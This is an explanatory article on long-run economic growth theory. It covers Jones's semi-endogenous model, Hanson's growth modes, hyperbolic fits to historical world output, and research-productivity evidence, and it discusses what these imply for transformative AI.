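# Long-run economic growth: semi-endogenous theory, exponential growth modes and what they imply for transformative AI

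## Growth rates, ideas and the record of world output

Long-run economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over decades and centuries, after booms and recessions average out. Economists who study it ask why output rises, and why for most of history it rose too slowly for almost anyone to notice in their lifetime. They disagree widely about future growth.

Charles I. Jones developed semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from deliberate research and new ideas get steadily harder to find, so lasting growth requires an ever larger research effort. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones applies the theory to living standards (output or income per person) and projects that their growth could fall from about 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson studies total world output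 since two million BC. He interprets that history as a few long eras of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last, and suggests that another could begin within a century, with output doubling every couple of weeks.

Jones expects growth to slow unless something dramatic changes, and he says machines that do research could be such a change. Hanson's projection of a new era assumes that a faster mode of growth is possible and that it would resemble the earlier modes.

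### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is a proportional increase per year. It is often easier to grasp as a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The shortcut is a little less accurate at high rates, so the table gives exact figures for growth that compounds once a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
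|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 231 years | 1.08 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 33 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 706 |
| About 6.7 billion percent | 2 weeks | 67 million after the first year alone |

Over a 70-year lifetime, average income quadruples if it grows 2 percent a year but rises by less than a quarter if it grows 0.3 percent a year.

The two projections also concern different quantities, since Jones's 0.3 percent is growth in output per person and Hanson's doublings are of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. GWP grows at roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. Much of this debate relies on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long compiled in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). On its conventional measure, GWP rose almost 160-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500, but population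 rose more than 100-fold, so output per person rose by only about half. Between 1950 and 2000, GWP grew by about 4 percent a year, with 1.8 percentage points from population and 2.1 from output per person.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the proportional rate stays constant, whatever the rate is. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, and then takes another 70 years to double again. In hyperbolic growth the rate itself climbs as the economy gets larger. David Roodman, who modelled the long-run record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a compact way to write both cases in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*:

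growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the level of output and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on output, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If such an economy starts at 1 percent a year, its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next twelve and a half. The doubling times add up to 100 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. Any B above 0 also leads to infinite output at a finite date. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so at a given growth rate a smaller B means a later date. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. With that value, an economy currently growing at 1 percent a year would reach infinite output in about 180 years.

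Infinite output is impossible, so a hyperbolic curve must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. The best-known example is a population forecast from 1960, which Roodman recounts in an essay for Open Philanthropy. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population figures and announced, jokingly, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A curve can still describe the past well when its extrapolation fails, and Roodman finds that a hyperbolic curve fits the output record well.

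### Two facts to explain

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for about 150 years, a nearly twentyfold increase. It plunged and rebounded around this trend during the Great Depression and the Second World War, but electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet did not visibly change the trend itself. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at the same rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, cites the steady trend but still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate.

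World output over ten thousand years looks nothing like a steady trend. De Long's totals, again on the conventional measure, give these averages:

| Period | Average growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04 percent | about 1,800 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.08 percent | about 900 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.4 percent | about 190 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1.2 percent | about 60 years |
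| 1900 to 1950 | 1.9 percent | about 36 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 4.0 percent | about 18 years |

The long averages hide some reversals. In the same data, world output fell by almost a fifth between 1100 and 1300. But the overall trend is clear, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which also uses De Long's data, reports that growth rates span five orders of magnitude.

The acceleration has since stopped. In the period covered by the last row of the table, growth was nearly 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1970 and about 3.4 percent from 1970 to 2000. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*, projects 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, rates at which output would double in 21 to 23 years. AI Impacts finds recent growth far behind the older trend. It suggests falling birth rates as a possible reason, since they would slow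 growth if a larger population was what had sped it up.

A theory of long-run growth therefore has to allow for both a century and a half of near-constant growth in a leading economy and the enormous speed-up that came before it. How far we can rely on the speed-up as evidence depends on how accurate the early estimates are.

### How economists estimate output before statistics

Nobody measured world output in prehistoric times, so De Long estimates it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. For 10,000 BC, his conventional measure uses a population of 4 million and an income of $344 per person in 1990 prices, which gives a world output of about $1.4 billion. Roodman does the same calculation with $400 per person, a standard figure for bare subsistence, and gets $1.6 billion.

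The income figures from 1820 onwards come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. De Long had to infer the earlier ones. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to earlier dates and concluded that, because population grew very slowly before 1800, income must have been close to the minimum on which people could survive and raise children.

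The inference has some support. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), his reissue of the estimates for Equitable Growth, De Long pointed out that population grew by an average of only 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BC to 1345, whereas well-fed settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation. Separate evidence from burials shows that adult men in preindustrial farming societies stood about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches today, which suggests severe and lasting malnutrition. However, De Long acknowledged that where data are lacking, "we can make data up out of thin air".

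Conventional statistics value past output at recent prices and leave out the benefit of entirely new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an extra factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without it. World output rises about 59-fold between 1800 and 2000 without the adjustment and about 234-fold with it. Hanson fitted his growth eras to the adjusted series, so some of the industrial speed-up in his data comes from De Long's judgement about new goods.

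De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. Hanson traces Kremer's numbers from 10,000 BC onward to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the earlier ones to a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. McEvedy and Jones defended their early estimates by saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They also preferred a lower figure for the year 1 partly because it fit a smoothly rising exponential curve better, which is a problem for anyone using the data to find out what shape the curve had.

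Most long-run population estimates agree with one another, although one source's estimate for 5000 BC is eight times as high as the others. De Long warned that agreement does not make the estimates right, and there is little independent evidence to check them against. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that only De Long's series and Maddison's were serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, and Maddison relies on the same atlas for the period before 1500. The series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* extends to 2025 but starts only in the year 1, and it takes its historical figures from Maddison and his successors.

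De Long derived early income from population growth, so his output figures before 1820 add almost no information to the population figures. Modern growth is so much faster than ancient growth that no plausible error could erase the difference. But the answers to finer questions, such as whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, depend on the least reliable figures.

### Ideas and productivity

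Most modern theories of why growth sped up, and why it then continued, start from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once.

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, built the modern theory of growth on this property. A firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical workforce. It does not need to invent the product again, because both factories can use the same design. Since doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, doubling them and improving the design must more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns. Because everyone can use the same ideas, each person's income depends on the total stock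 of ideas in use, not on the number of ideas per person. The number of machines per person does matter, because a machine shared among twice as many workers helps each of them less.

Ideas are hard to count, so economists usually look for their effects in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain. If a bakery takes on 4 percent more bakers, installs 4 percent more ovens and bakes 10 percent more bread, the added inputs account for 4 percentage points of the increase. The other 6 are TFP growth, perhaps because someone found a quicker way to prove the dough. For a whole economy, economists weight the growth of capital and the growth of labour by their shares of total income and subtract both from the growth of output.

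Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so things other than ideas affect it. Jones notes that TFP in Italy and Spain declined for two decades. Because neither country had lost the knowledge of how to make things, he concludes that their economies were putting workers and capital to worse use. A rise in TFP can likewise come from better use of existing knowledge.

### Level effects and growth effects

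A level effect raises an economy's income by a fixed percentage above its old path, while a growth effect permanently raises its growth rate. For example, two people earn the same salary and get a 2 percent raise every year. One wins a promotion worth 10 percent and then goes back to the usual raises, so she stays 10 percent ahead of her old path for the rest of her career. The other negotiates annual raises of 3 percent. He overtakes her after about ten years, and after fifty he earns 63 percent more than he would have on the old terms.

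In real economies, level effects are easy to mistake for growth effects because they can take a very long time to arrive. A change that eventually doubles income, spread over fifty years, adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards. Jones argues that longer schooling works this way. Incomes rise faster while each generation spends more years in education than the last, but lifespan limits how long people can stay in school. Fifty years of strong growth, or a burst of growth from a new technology, may therefore be a poor guide to the rate an economy can sustain.

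### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" to set a very high bar. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He adds three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably qualify:

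- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI that could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, if it were good enough in a few areas that matter. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, readers tend to take the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, when Open Philanthropy had in mind a change as large as the original Industrial Revolution.

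Economists have adopted the term. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses Karnofsky's definition and stresses that the transition would take much less time than earlier transitions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, who wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, prefer a measurable threshold. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they count AI as transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. American TFP has grown roughly 1 percent a year over the past half-century, so the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent a year.

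Karnofsky's comparison can imply much faster growth. On De Long's conventional measure, world output grew about ten times as fast in the second half of the twentieth century as between 1500 and 1800. Another tenfold increase, from today's roughly 3 percent, would mean growth of about 30 percent a year, the threshold many economists use for explosive growth. An economy could therefore pass the TFP test and still fall far short of a second industrial revolution.

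## Why long-run growth depends on population growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory starts from the claims that people have to find ideas and that everyone can use an idea once someone has found it. If both are true, income per person depends on how many people are looking for ideas. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) traces this argument to William Petty, an early writer on taxation, who wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. In the 1960s the economists Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus each derived a stronger result, that growth in income per person depends on population growth. Nordhaus called this a "peculiar result", but Phelps soon came to believe it, and wrote that he would not want past populations to have been half as large because the world might have lost Mozart.

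### The model line by line

The simplest version of the theory, which Jones sets out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, leaves out machines, land and schooling. A population L consists of R researchers and L − R workers who make goods. Output, Y, depends on the number of those workers and on the stock of ideas, A:

Y = A^σ × (L − R)

Here σ measures how much ideas raise output. If σ is 1, a 10 percent larger stock of ideas lets every worker produce 10 percent more.

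The stock of ideas grows through research:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of ideas. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises by only about 41 percent because researchers duplicate so much of each other's work. The A^(−β) term captures how progress gets harder as ideas accumulate. If β is 3, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate to an eighth for the same number of researchers.

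Old ideas can still help researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to the stock of ideas as it grows, but that addition is a smaller share of the stock. If β is above 1, even the absolute addition shrinks. Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder.

To complete the model, suppose that the population grows at a constant rate n and that a constant fraction s of it does research, so R = sL. Dividing output by population then gives income per person:

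Y/L = A^σ × (1 − s)

Because s is constant, income per person grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas. The equation contains the whole stock A rather than A divided by L because ideas are nonrival.

That leaves the growth rate of ideas, which equals R^λ divided by A^β. A fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate. R grows at rate n, so R^λ grows at λn. If g is the growth rate of ideas, A^β grows at βg. Constant growth therefore requires

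λn = βg

which means that g = λn/β. Multiplying by σ gives the growth rate of income per person:

long-run growth per person = λσn/β = γn

The growth rate of ideas moves towards λn/β from either side. When it is above λn/β, research difficulty rises faster than research effort, so growth slows. When it is below, the reverse happens. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds capital, research spending and obsolescence to the model and finds the same long-run dependence on population. It also finds that the economy can cycle instead of approaching this rate smoothly. If accumulated knowledge makes research hard enough, new ideas can fail to replace obsolete ones, so knowledge shrinks and research gets easier again. The paper presents the parameter values behind its more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not a description of any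 real economy.

Suppose σ and λ are 1, β is 3 (close to an estimate for the whole American economy) and the population grows 1 percent a year. Ideas and income per person then both grow about 0.33 percent a year. Doubling the stock of ideas takes eight times as many researchers, because 2 cubed is 8. The population doubles about every 70 years, so it takes about 210 years to grow eightfold, and income per person doubles in the same time.

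If the population stopped growing, researchers would keep finding ideas, but income growth would slow toward zero. Starting from a growth rate of 0.33 percent a year, income would take 700 years to double and another 5,600 years to double again.

The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces growth, but the growth rate depends on something outside it. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), who credit the term to Jones, point out that in practice this outside factor has to be population, since it is hard to think of anything else that can keep growing and that nobody manufactures.

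### What happens when more people do research

Suppose the economy in the example permanently raises the share of its people in research from 1 percent to 2 percent. The number of researchers doubles at once, and so does the growth rate of ideas. But because ideas accumulate faster, research also gets harder more quickly. The table compares income per person with what it would have been without the change.

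| Years after the change | Growth of ideas per year | Income per person against the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 percent | 1 percent lower |
| 10 | 0.61 percent | 2 percent higher |
| 25 | 0.55 percent | 6 percent higher |
| 50 | 0.48 percent | 11 percent higher |
| 100 | 0.41 percent | 17 percent higher |
| 200 | 0.36 percent | 22 percent higher |
| Eventually | 0.33 percent | 25 percent higher |

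Doubling the research share s lowers income at first because fewer people are making goods, and income takes about three years to recover. It then pulls ahead of its old path for centuries, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it started. This is because the long-run growth rate, γn, does not depend on s. Doubling s therefore raises the level of income, slowly but by a fairly large amount.

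Half of the extra growth in this example is gone after about 40 years. Jones makes the same calculation for an economy whose ideas initially grow 2 percent a year and whose long-run rate is 1 percent. Half the gap closes in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. Research effort also grows faster in the first case, because a higher β requires faster growth in research effort to produce the same long-run rate. A society that keeps raising its research share can therefore grow faster than γn for generations, and Jones attributes most American growth since 1950 to temporary changes of this kind.

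A permanent research subsidy likewise makes people richer without raising the economy's long-run growth rate. It could even lower that rate. Jones notes that people choose how many children to have, and may have fewer if the subsidy draws them into research. The subsidy could still be worthwhile, because a higher growth rate in the distant future doesn't necessarily mean greater welfare.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

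Romer's 1990 model of growth through ideas amounts to setting β at 0. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, condenses its central assumption into one line:

growth rate of A = δ × R

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Past discoveries now help researchers exactly enough to keep proportional progress equally easy forever. A fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed growth rate, and a permanently higher research share has a growth effect. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and separately Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, built models with the same property soon afterwards. Growth in these models is fully endogenous, since it needs no outside source such as a rising population.

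A rising population is a problem for these models. If the population grows 1 percent a year and the share of people doing research stays constant, they imply that the economic growth rate doubles every 70 years, from 2 percent to 4 percent and then to 8.

Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. Jones later reported that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. By Romer's equation, that should have raised growth from 2 percent to about 16 percent. But American income per person grew by an average of 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994, compared with 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929.

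Jones kept most of Romer's theory but changed the exponent, calling Romer's value "completely arbitrary". *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) quotes this phrase with approval. Samuel Kortum in 1997 and Paul Segerstrom in 1998 arrived at similar models, partly to explain why the number of US patents granted each year to American inventors showed no strong trend between about 1910 and 1990, although the economy kept growing. In their models, each idea raises productivity by a percentage and the next idea is harder to find, so a steady flow of ideas, and therefore steady growth, requires a growing number of researchers.

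Making β very small instead of zero does not reconcile Romer's model with the growth record. Jones accepted in 2004 that the evidence did not necessarily exclude a β of 0.05, and that such an economy could not differ much from one with a β of 0. But with σ and λ at 1 and population growth of 1 percent, a β of 0.05 implies long-run growth of 20 percent a year.

Other economists accepted the objection but changed the model in a different way. In *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998), Alwyn Young agreed that research effort had risen across the rich countries while growth stagnated or declined. He and several others proposed that a larger economy also develops more kinds of products, so its researchers are spread across more of them. If the number of products rises in proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. In these models,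 a subsidy that put more researchers on every product would raise growth permanently, as in Romer's model.

Jones shows that this works only if two conditions hold exactly. Within each product line, β must be 0, an assumption that he and his co-authors later tested on individual technologies. The number of products must also grow at the same rate as population. If it grows more slowly, research per product increases and growth accelerates again. If it grows faster, research per product falls towards zero, and the only remaining growth is proportional to population growth. Even when both conditions hold, part of the growth in these models still comes from population, because a larger economy has more product varieties.

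### Better researchers instead of more researchers

Education might offer another way out. If each generation of researchers were more skilled than the last, a constant number of them could supply ever more research effort. Robert Lucas built a growth model in 1988 in which skill, or human capital, grows in this way. Jones uses a more general equation to show what the result depends on:

yearly change in skill = u × h^ψ − d × h

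Here h is a person's skill, u is the share of time spent learning, d is the rate at which skill fades, and ψ (psi) measures how much existing skill helps with learning more. If ψ is below 1, skill levels off once learning only just makes up for forgetting. More study raises this level. With ψ at 0.5, for example, doubling the time spent learning eventually quadruples skill, which then stops growing. Skill can grow exponentially with constant study time only if ψ is exactly 1, as Lucas assumed.

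Assuming that ψ equals 1 is demanding, because it requires a child whose parents have twice the skill to learn twice as much in an hour at school. Children of skilled parents may well learn more than others, but Jones finds essentially no evidence that they learn proportionally more. The assumption also implies that countries with more schooling should grow permanently faster, and that growth should have sped up as schooling lengthened during the twentieth century, but neither happened. According to Horii, Lucas wrote that he favored the equation because it "exhibits sustained per-capita income growth", so he chose it for its result.

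Each extra year of schooling raises earnings by a roughly constant percentage, but this does not support Lucas, because people cannot keep adding years of schooling. If a year adds 5 percent, 20 years of education make someone about 2.7 times as productive as a person with none, and the same 20 years will give the next generation the same gain. Skills can also improve because the stock of ideas has grown, as when a young surgeon learns operations that did not exist thirty years earlier. But these improvements depend on the researchers who produced the new ideas, so they cannot replace those researchers.

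### Whether population growth is an equally special assumption

Critics can turn this argument against semi-endogenous theory. A population that grows at a constant rate n adds people each year in proportion to its size. Lucas needed the same kind of equation for skill and Romer for ideas. Jones (1998) concedes in *Population and Ideas* that all growth models have such an equation somewhere, and concludes that economists should have to justify their choice. A slide in *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023) lists where the main models place this equation. The right-hand column below gives the claim each placement requires.

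| Model | What grows in proportion to itself | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, with steady technical progress | Technology | Technology improves at a fixed rate for unexplained reasons |
| "AK" models | Capital | Twice the capital produces twice the output, and so twice the new investment |
| Lucas | Skill | People with twice the skill learn twice as much per hour |
| Romer | Ideas | Twice the ideas make each researcher twice as productive |
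| Semi-endogenous | Population | Twice as many people have twice as many children |

Jones defends the last row by asking what happens if each quantity doubles while people's behaviour stays the same. Doubling physical capital is usually estimated to raise output by only about a quarter. There is no particular reason to expect an exact doubling for skill or ideas, but there is for population, because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Jones compares this to cell division, noting that bacteria that double every 20 minutes would, if nothing stopped them, weigh as much as the Earth within two days. He adds that population growth is a historical fact, so economists can take it as given and study what follows for incomes.

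Population growth raises income per person only in combination with the increasing returns that come from sharing ideas, as Jones acknowledges. The theory does not require these returns to have an exact value. If β is 2.9 instead of 3, long-run growth in the earlier example changes only from 0.33 to 0.34 percent. Romer's conclusion that a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever, however, holds if β is 0 but is false if β is 0.1.

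The defence justifies the form of the population equation, but it does not show that n will stay constant, or even positive. Bacteria double at a steady rate only while they have enough nutrients, and human birth rates depend on what people want. Jones grants that his argument cannot guarantee population growth forever. The formula γn therefore gives the growth that a particular rate of population growth can support while that rate lasts. A shrinking population needs a separate analysis.

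Horii questions whether a growth model needs any exponential process. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by valuing the goods of two consecutive years at the same prices, then chaining the yearly rates together. In Horii's model, the population is constant and the same number of new goods appears every year. As each good ages, it gets cheaper relative to newer ones, and spending keeps moving towards the newer goods. Measured GDP can then grow at a constant rate forever, although neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any good grows exponentially.

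If modern economies work that way, steady GDP growth could outlast population growth. But Horii notes that measured growth of this kind may not bring an equal long-run rise in welfare, and welfare is closer to what Jones's model, with its single consumption good, describes.

### Why the theory applies to the world and not to single countries

Comparisons between countries seem to contradict the theory. Many of the countries with the fastest-growing populations are in Africa and have had some of the slowest growth in income per person. China and India were poor for most of the twentieth century despite their large populations, while Luxembourg became rich with a small one.

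Nearly all countries eventually use discoveries from everywhere else, so Jones warns against applying the model to national data. R has to stand for all the researchers whose discoveries spread around the world, and n for the growth rate of the population that supplies them. A country's income also depends on its schools, laws and institutions, which affect how well it uses the shared stock of ideas. France's economy could grow even with a constant population if the number of researchers elsewhere kept rising.

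A cleaner test would need societies that could not learn from one another, and Jones describes one that the economist Michael Kremer found in prehistory. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off five regions from each other: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. All of them probably began with similar hunter-gatherer technology. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, with the largest population, had the most advanced technology and was sending out explorers. The Americas had cities and farming, Australia had boomerangs and sophisticated stone tools, and Tasmania had changed little. Everyone on Flinders Island, which probably had fewer than 500 people, had died. The ranking by technology matches the ranking by initial population exactly. But the comparison covers only five places, which also differed in climate, land and native species.

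Modern statistical studies have to separate the effect of a country's size from the effects of trade and institutions. Francisco Alcalá and Antonio Ciccone, who adjusted for both, estimated that a 10 percent larger workforce goes with about 2 percent higher output per worker in the long run. Robert Hall and Jones found an effect a quarter as large, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Xavier Sala-i-Martin ran four million regressions on differences in growth between countries and did not find that population size reliably predicted them.

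These figures depend on how quickly ideas cross borders as well as on γ, so none of them is an estimate of γ. If every discovery reached every country immediately, large countries would have no advantage over small ones, however much the world gained from having more researchers.

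## Evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find

In 1995 Jones used economy-wide totals to argue that β, the rate at which proportional improvements get harder to find, is above 0, rather than 0 as Romer assumed. But those totals could look the same if progress on each product stayed as easy as ever while researchers spread out over more products. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues therefore tested whether β is 0 for individual technologies and firms as well as for the American economy.

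### Testing whether β is zero

The test measures research productivity, which is the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers working to raise it. If β is 0 and researchers do not duplicate each other's work, research productivity stays constant, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

Bloom and his co-authors count researchers by dividing total research spending by the wage of a scientist. As the OECD explains, this gives the number of scientists the money could hire if none of it went to equipment. A laboratory with a $10 million budget, in a country where scientists earn $100,000, counts as 100 effective researchers even if it employs only 60.

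Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If β were 0, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too, to more than 600 percent a year.

In steady growth, λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of ideas. For chips, research grew about 7 percent a year and ideas grew 35 percent, so if λ is 1, β is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2.

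Crop yields grow much more slowly than chip density. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the study's conclusion, reports that yields of major American crops rose about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew sixfold to 24-fold. Jones reports a β of 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s while TFP growth has stayed flat or declined, which gives a β of about 3.

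| Case | β, if λ is 1 | Research needed to keep the same growth rate once productivity has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy | 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Research productivity can fall rapidly even when β is low. In chips it fell by about 7 percent a year, but density doubled more than twenty times over the period, so each doubling required only about 15 percent more research than the one before.

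If researchers duplicate each other's work, every β in the table is too high. With λ at 0.5, each would be half as large. The long-run growth rate would not change, because γ depends on the ratio of λ to β, which the test measures.

Estimates of β are also above 0 for medical research, where progress is measured by falling deaths from cancer and heart disease, and for publicly traded American firms. The blog Nintil notes that Böing and Hünermund applied the same method to firms in Germany and China in 2020 and found the same decline in research productivity.

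### Problems in counting researchers

Official statistics miss a lot of research. Jones suggests that the effort of starting a new firm should arguably count, but it usually doesn't. Missing a constant fraction of research would leave β unchanged, because the estimate uses only growth rates. But if formal research replaced informal tinkering, true effort rose by less than the recorded twentyfold.

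However, informal research would have to have been very large for β to be 0. If it has stayed constant since the 1930s, it would need to have been 18 times as large as formal research at the start for total effort to have merely doubled, and with a β of 0 even a doubling should have doubled the growth rate. Americans also use discoveries from Germany, Japan and increasingly China, so leaving out fast-growing research abroad creates an error in the other direction, making β look too low.

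Deflating research spending by wages does not create the result either. Scientists' wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so deflating by prices would show an even larger increase in research effort. If part of the rise in wages reflects more capable scientists, deflating by wages understates that increase.

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average scientist has become less capable. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability falls as the profession expands. They combined data on earnings in different sectors with a semi-endogenous growth model and concluded that this fall in ability accounts for a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. That part of the decline should stop when research stops taking a larger share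 of the workforce. The long-run β would then be lower than the historical figures suggest, and a given rate of population growth could support faster economic growth.

The choice of technologies could also affect the results. Corn, soybeans and chips are all established products, and a researcher who finds few improvements left to make in corn can move to something newer. The figures for the whole economy include such moves and also show research productivity falling, but they depend on the assumption that TFP growth measures the growth of ideas.

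### Patents as a direct measure of ideas

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, drop that assumption. They use patents to measure ideas, and study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Their data cover 1977 to 2021 and link American patents to Census records of nearly all private firms with employees. In these records, as in the earlier study, research spending roughly triples while the growth rate of sales per worker barely changes.

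Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose. Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the paper, puts the increase at about 50 percent since 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the increase is uncertain. Among publicly traded firms, the ratio fell. That decline helped motivate the first semi-endogenous models, but these firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Manufacturers' share of them fell from 73 to 12 percent.

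Extra research spending also seems to produce more patents than it used to. When a firm raised its spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent at the end. Fort and her colleagues found a significant decline in patenting that research spending could not explain in only two of 18 versions of their estimate.

Patents becoming easier to get does not seem to explain all this, because citations from other firms and breakthrough patents per research dollar also rose, and the link between patents and growth did not weaken. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The paper acknowledges that these are correlations, so they may partly reflect successful firms both patenting more and selling more.

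β can be above zero even if the number of patents per researcher stays constant, because β concerns proportional growth. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year. If the existing stock is 1,000 patents, it grows 10 percent a year, but once the stock reaches 10,000, the same output adds only 1 percent. If each patent adds the same amount to the stock of ideas, β is 1 in this example. A β of 0 would require patents per researcher to rise in proportion to the stock.

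Fort and colleagues recognise the distinction and note that their firm-level estimates predict the flow of patents, not its growth rate. They add that the total American stock of patents has grown faster over the period, which is harder to reconcile with a high β. However, patents predict only just over a quarter of patenting firms' sales growth between 1977 and 2017. Unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting scarcer, a possibility the paper leaves open.

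Some direct evidence also supports the mechanism behind a positive β. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, inventors make their first invention at a later age and work in larger teams. Fort and her colleagues cite this work but point out that it uses a model, not data on output, to connect these changes to economic growth.

### Scarcer ideas or worse markets

If firms still find ideas as easily as before, something else must explain why tripling research has not brought faster growth. Ideas may now spread less well from the firms that develop them. Fort estimates that the part of growth common to all patenting firms, after accounting for their own patents, fell after the early 2000s. American firms have also moved production abroad, so their domestic sales may understate the effect of their research.

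An Asterisk article argues that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. It cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing as before while less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of a related decline in business dynamism to lagging firms catching up with leaders more slowly. When ideas spread slowly, research can look less productive than it is. For example, if farmers never hear of a better seed, a study of crop yields will show no benefit from the research that produced it.

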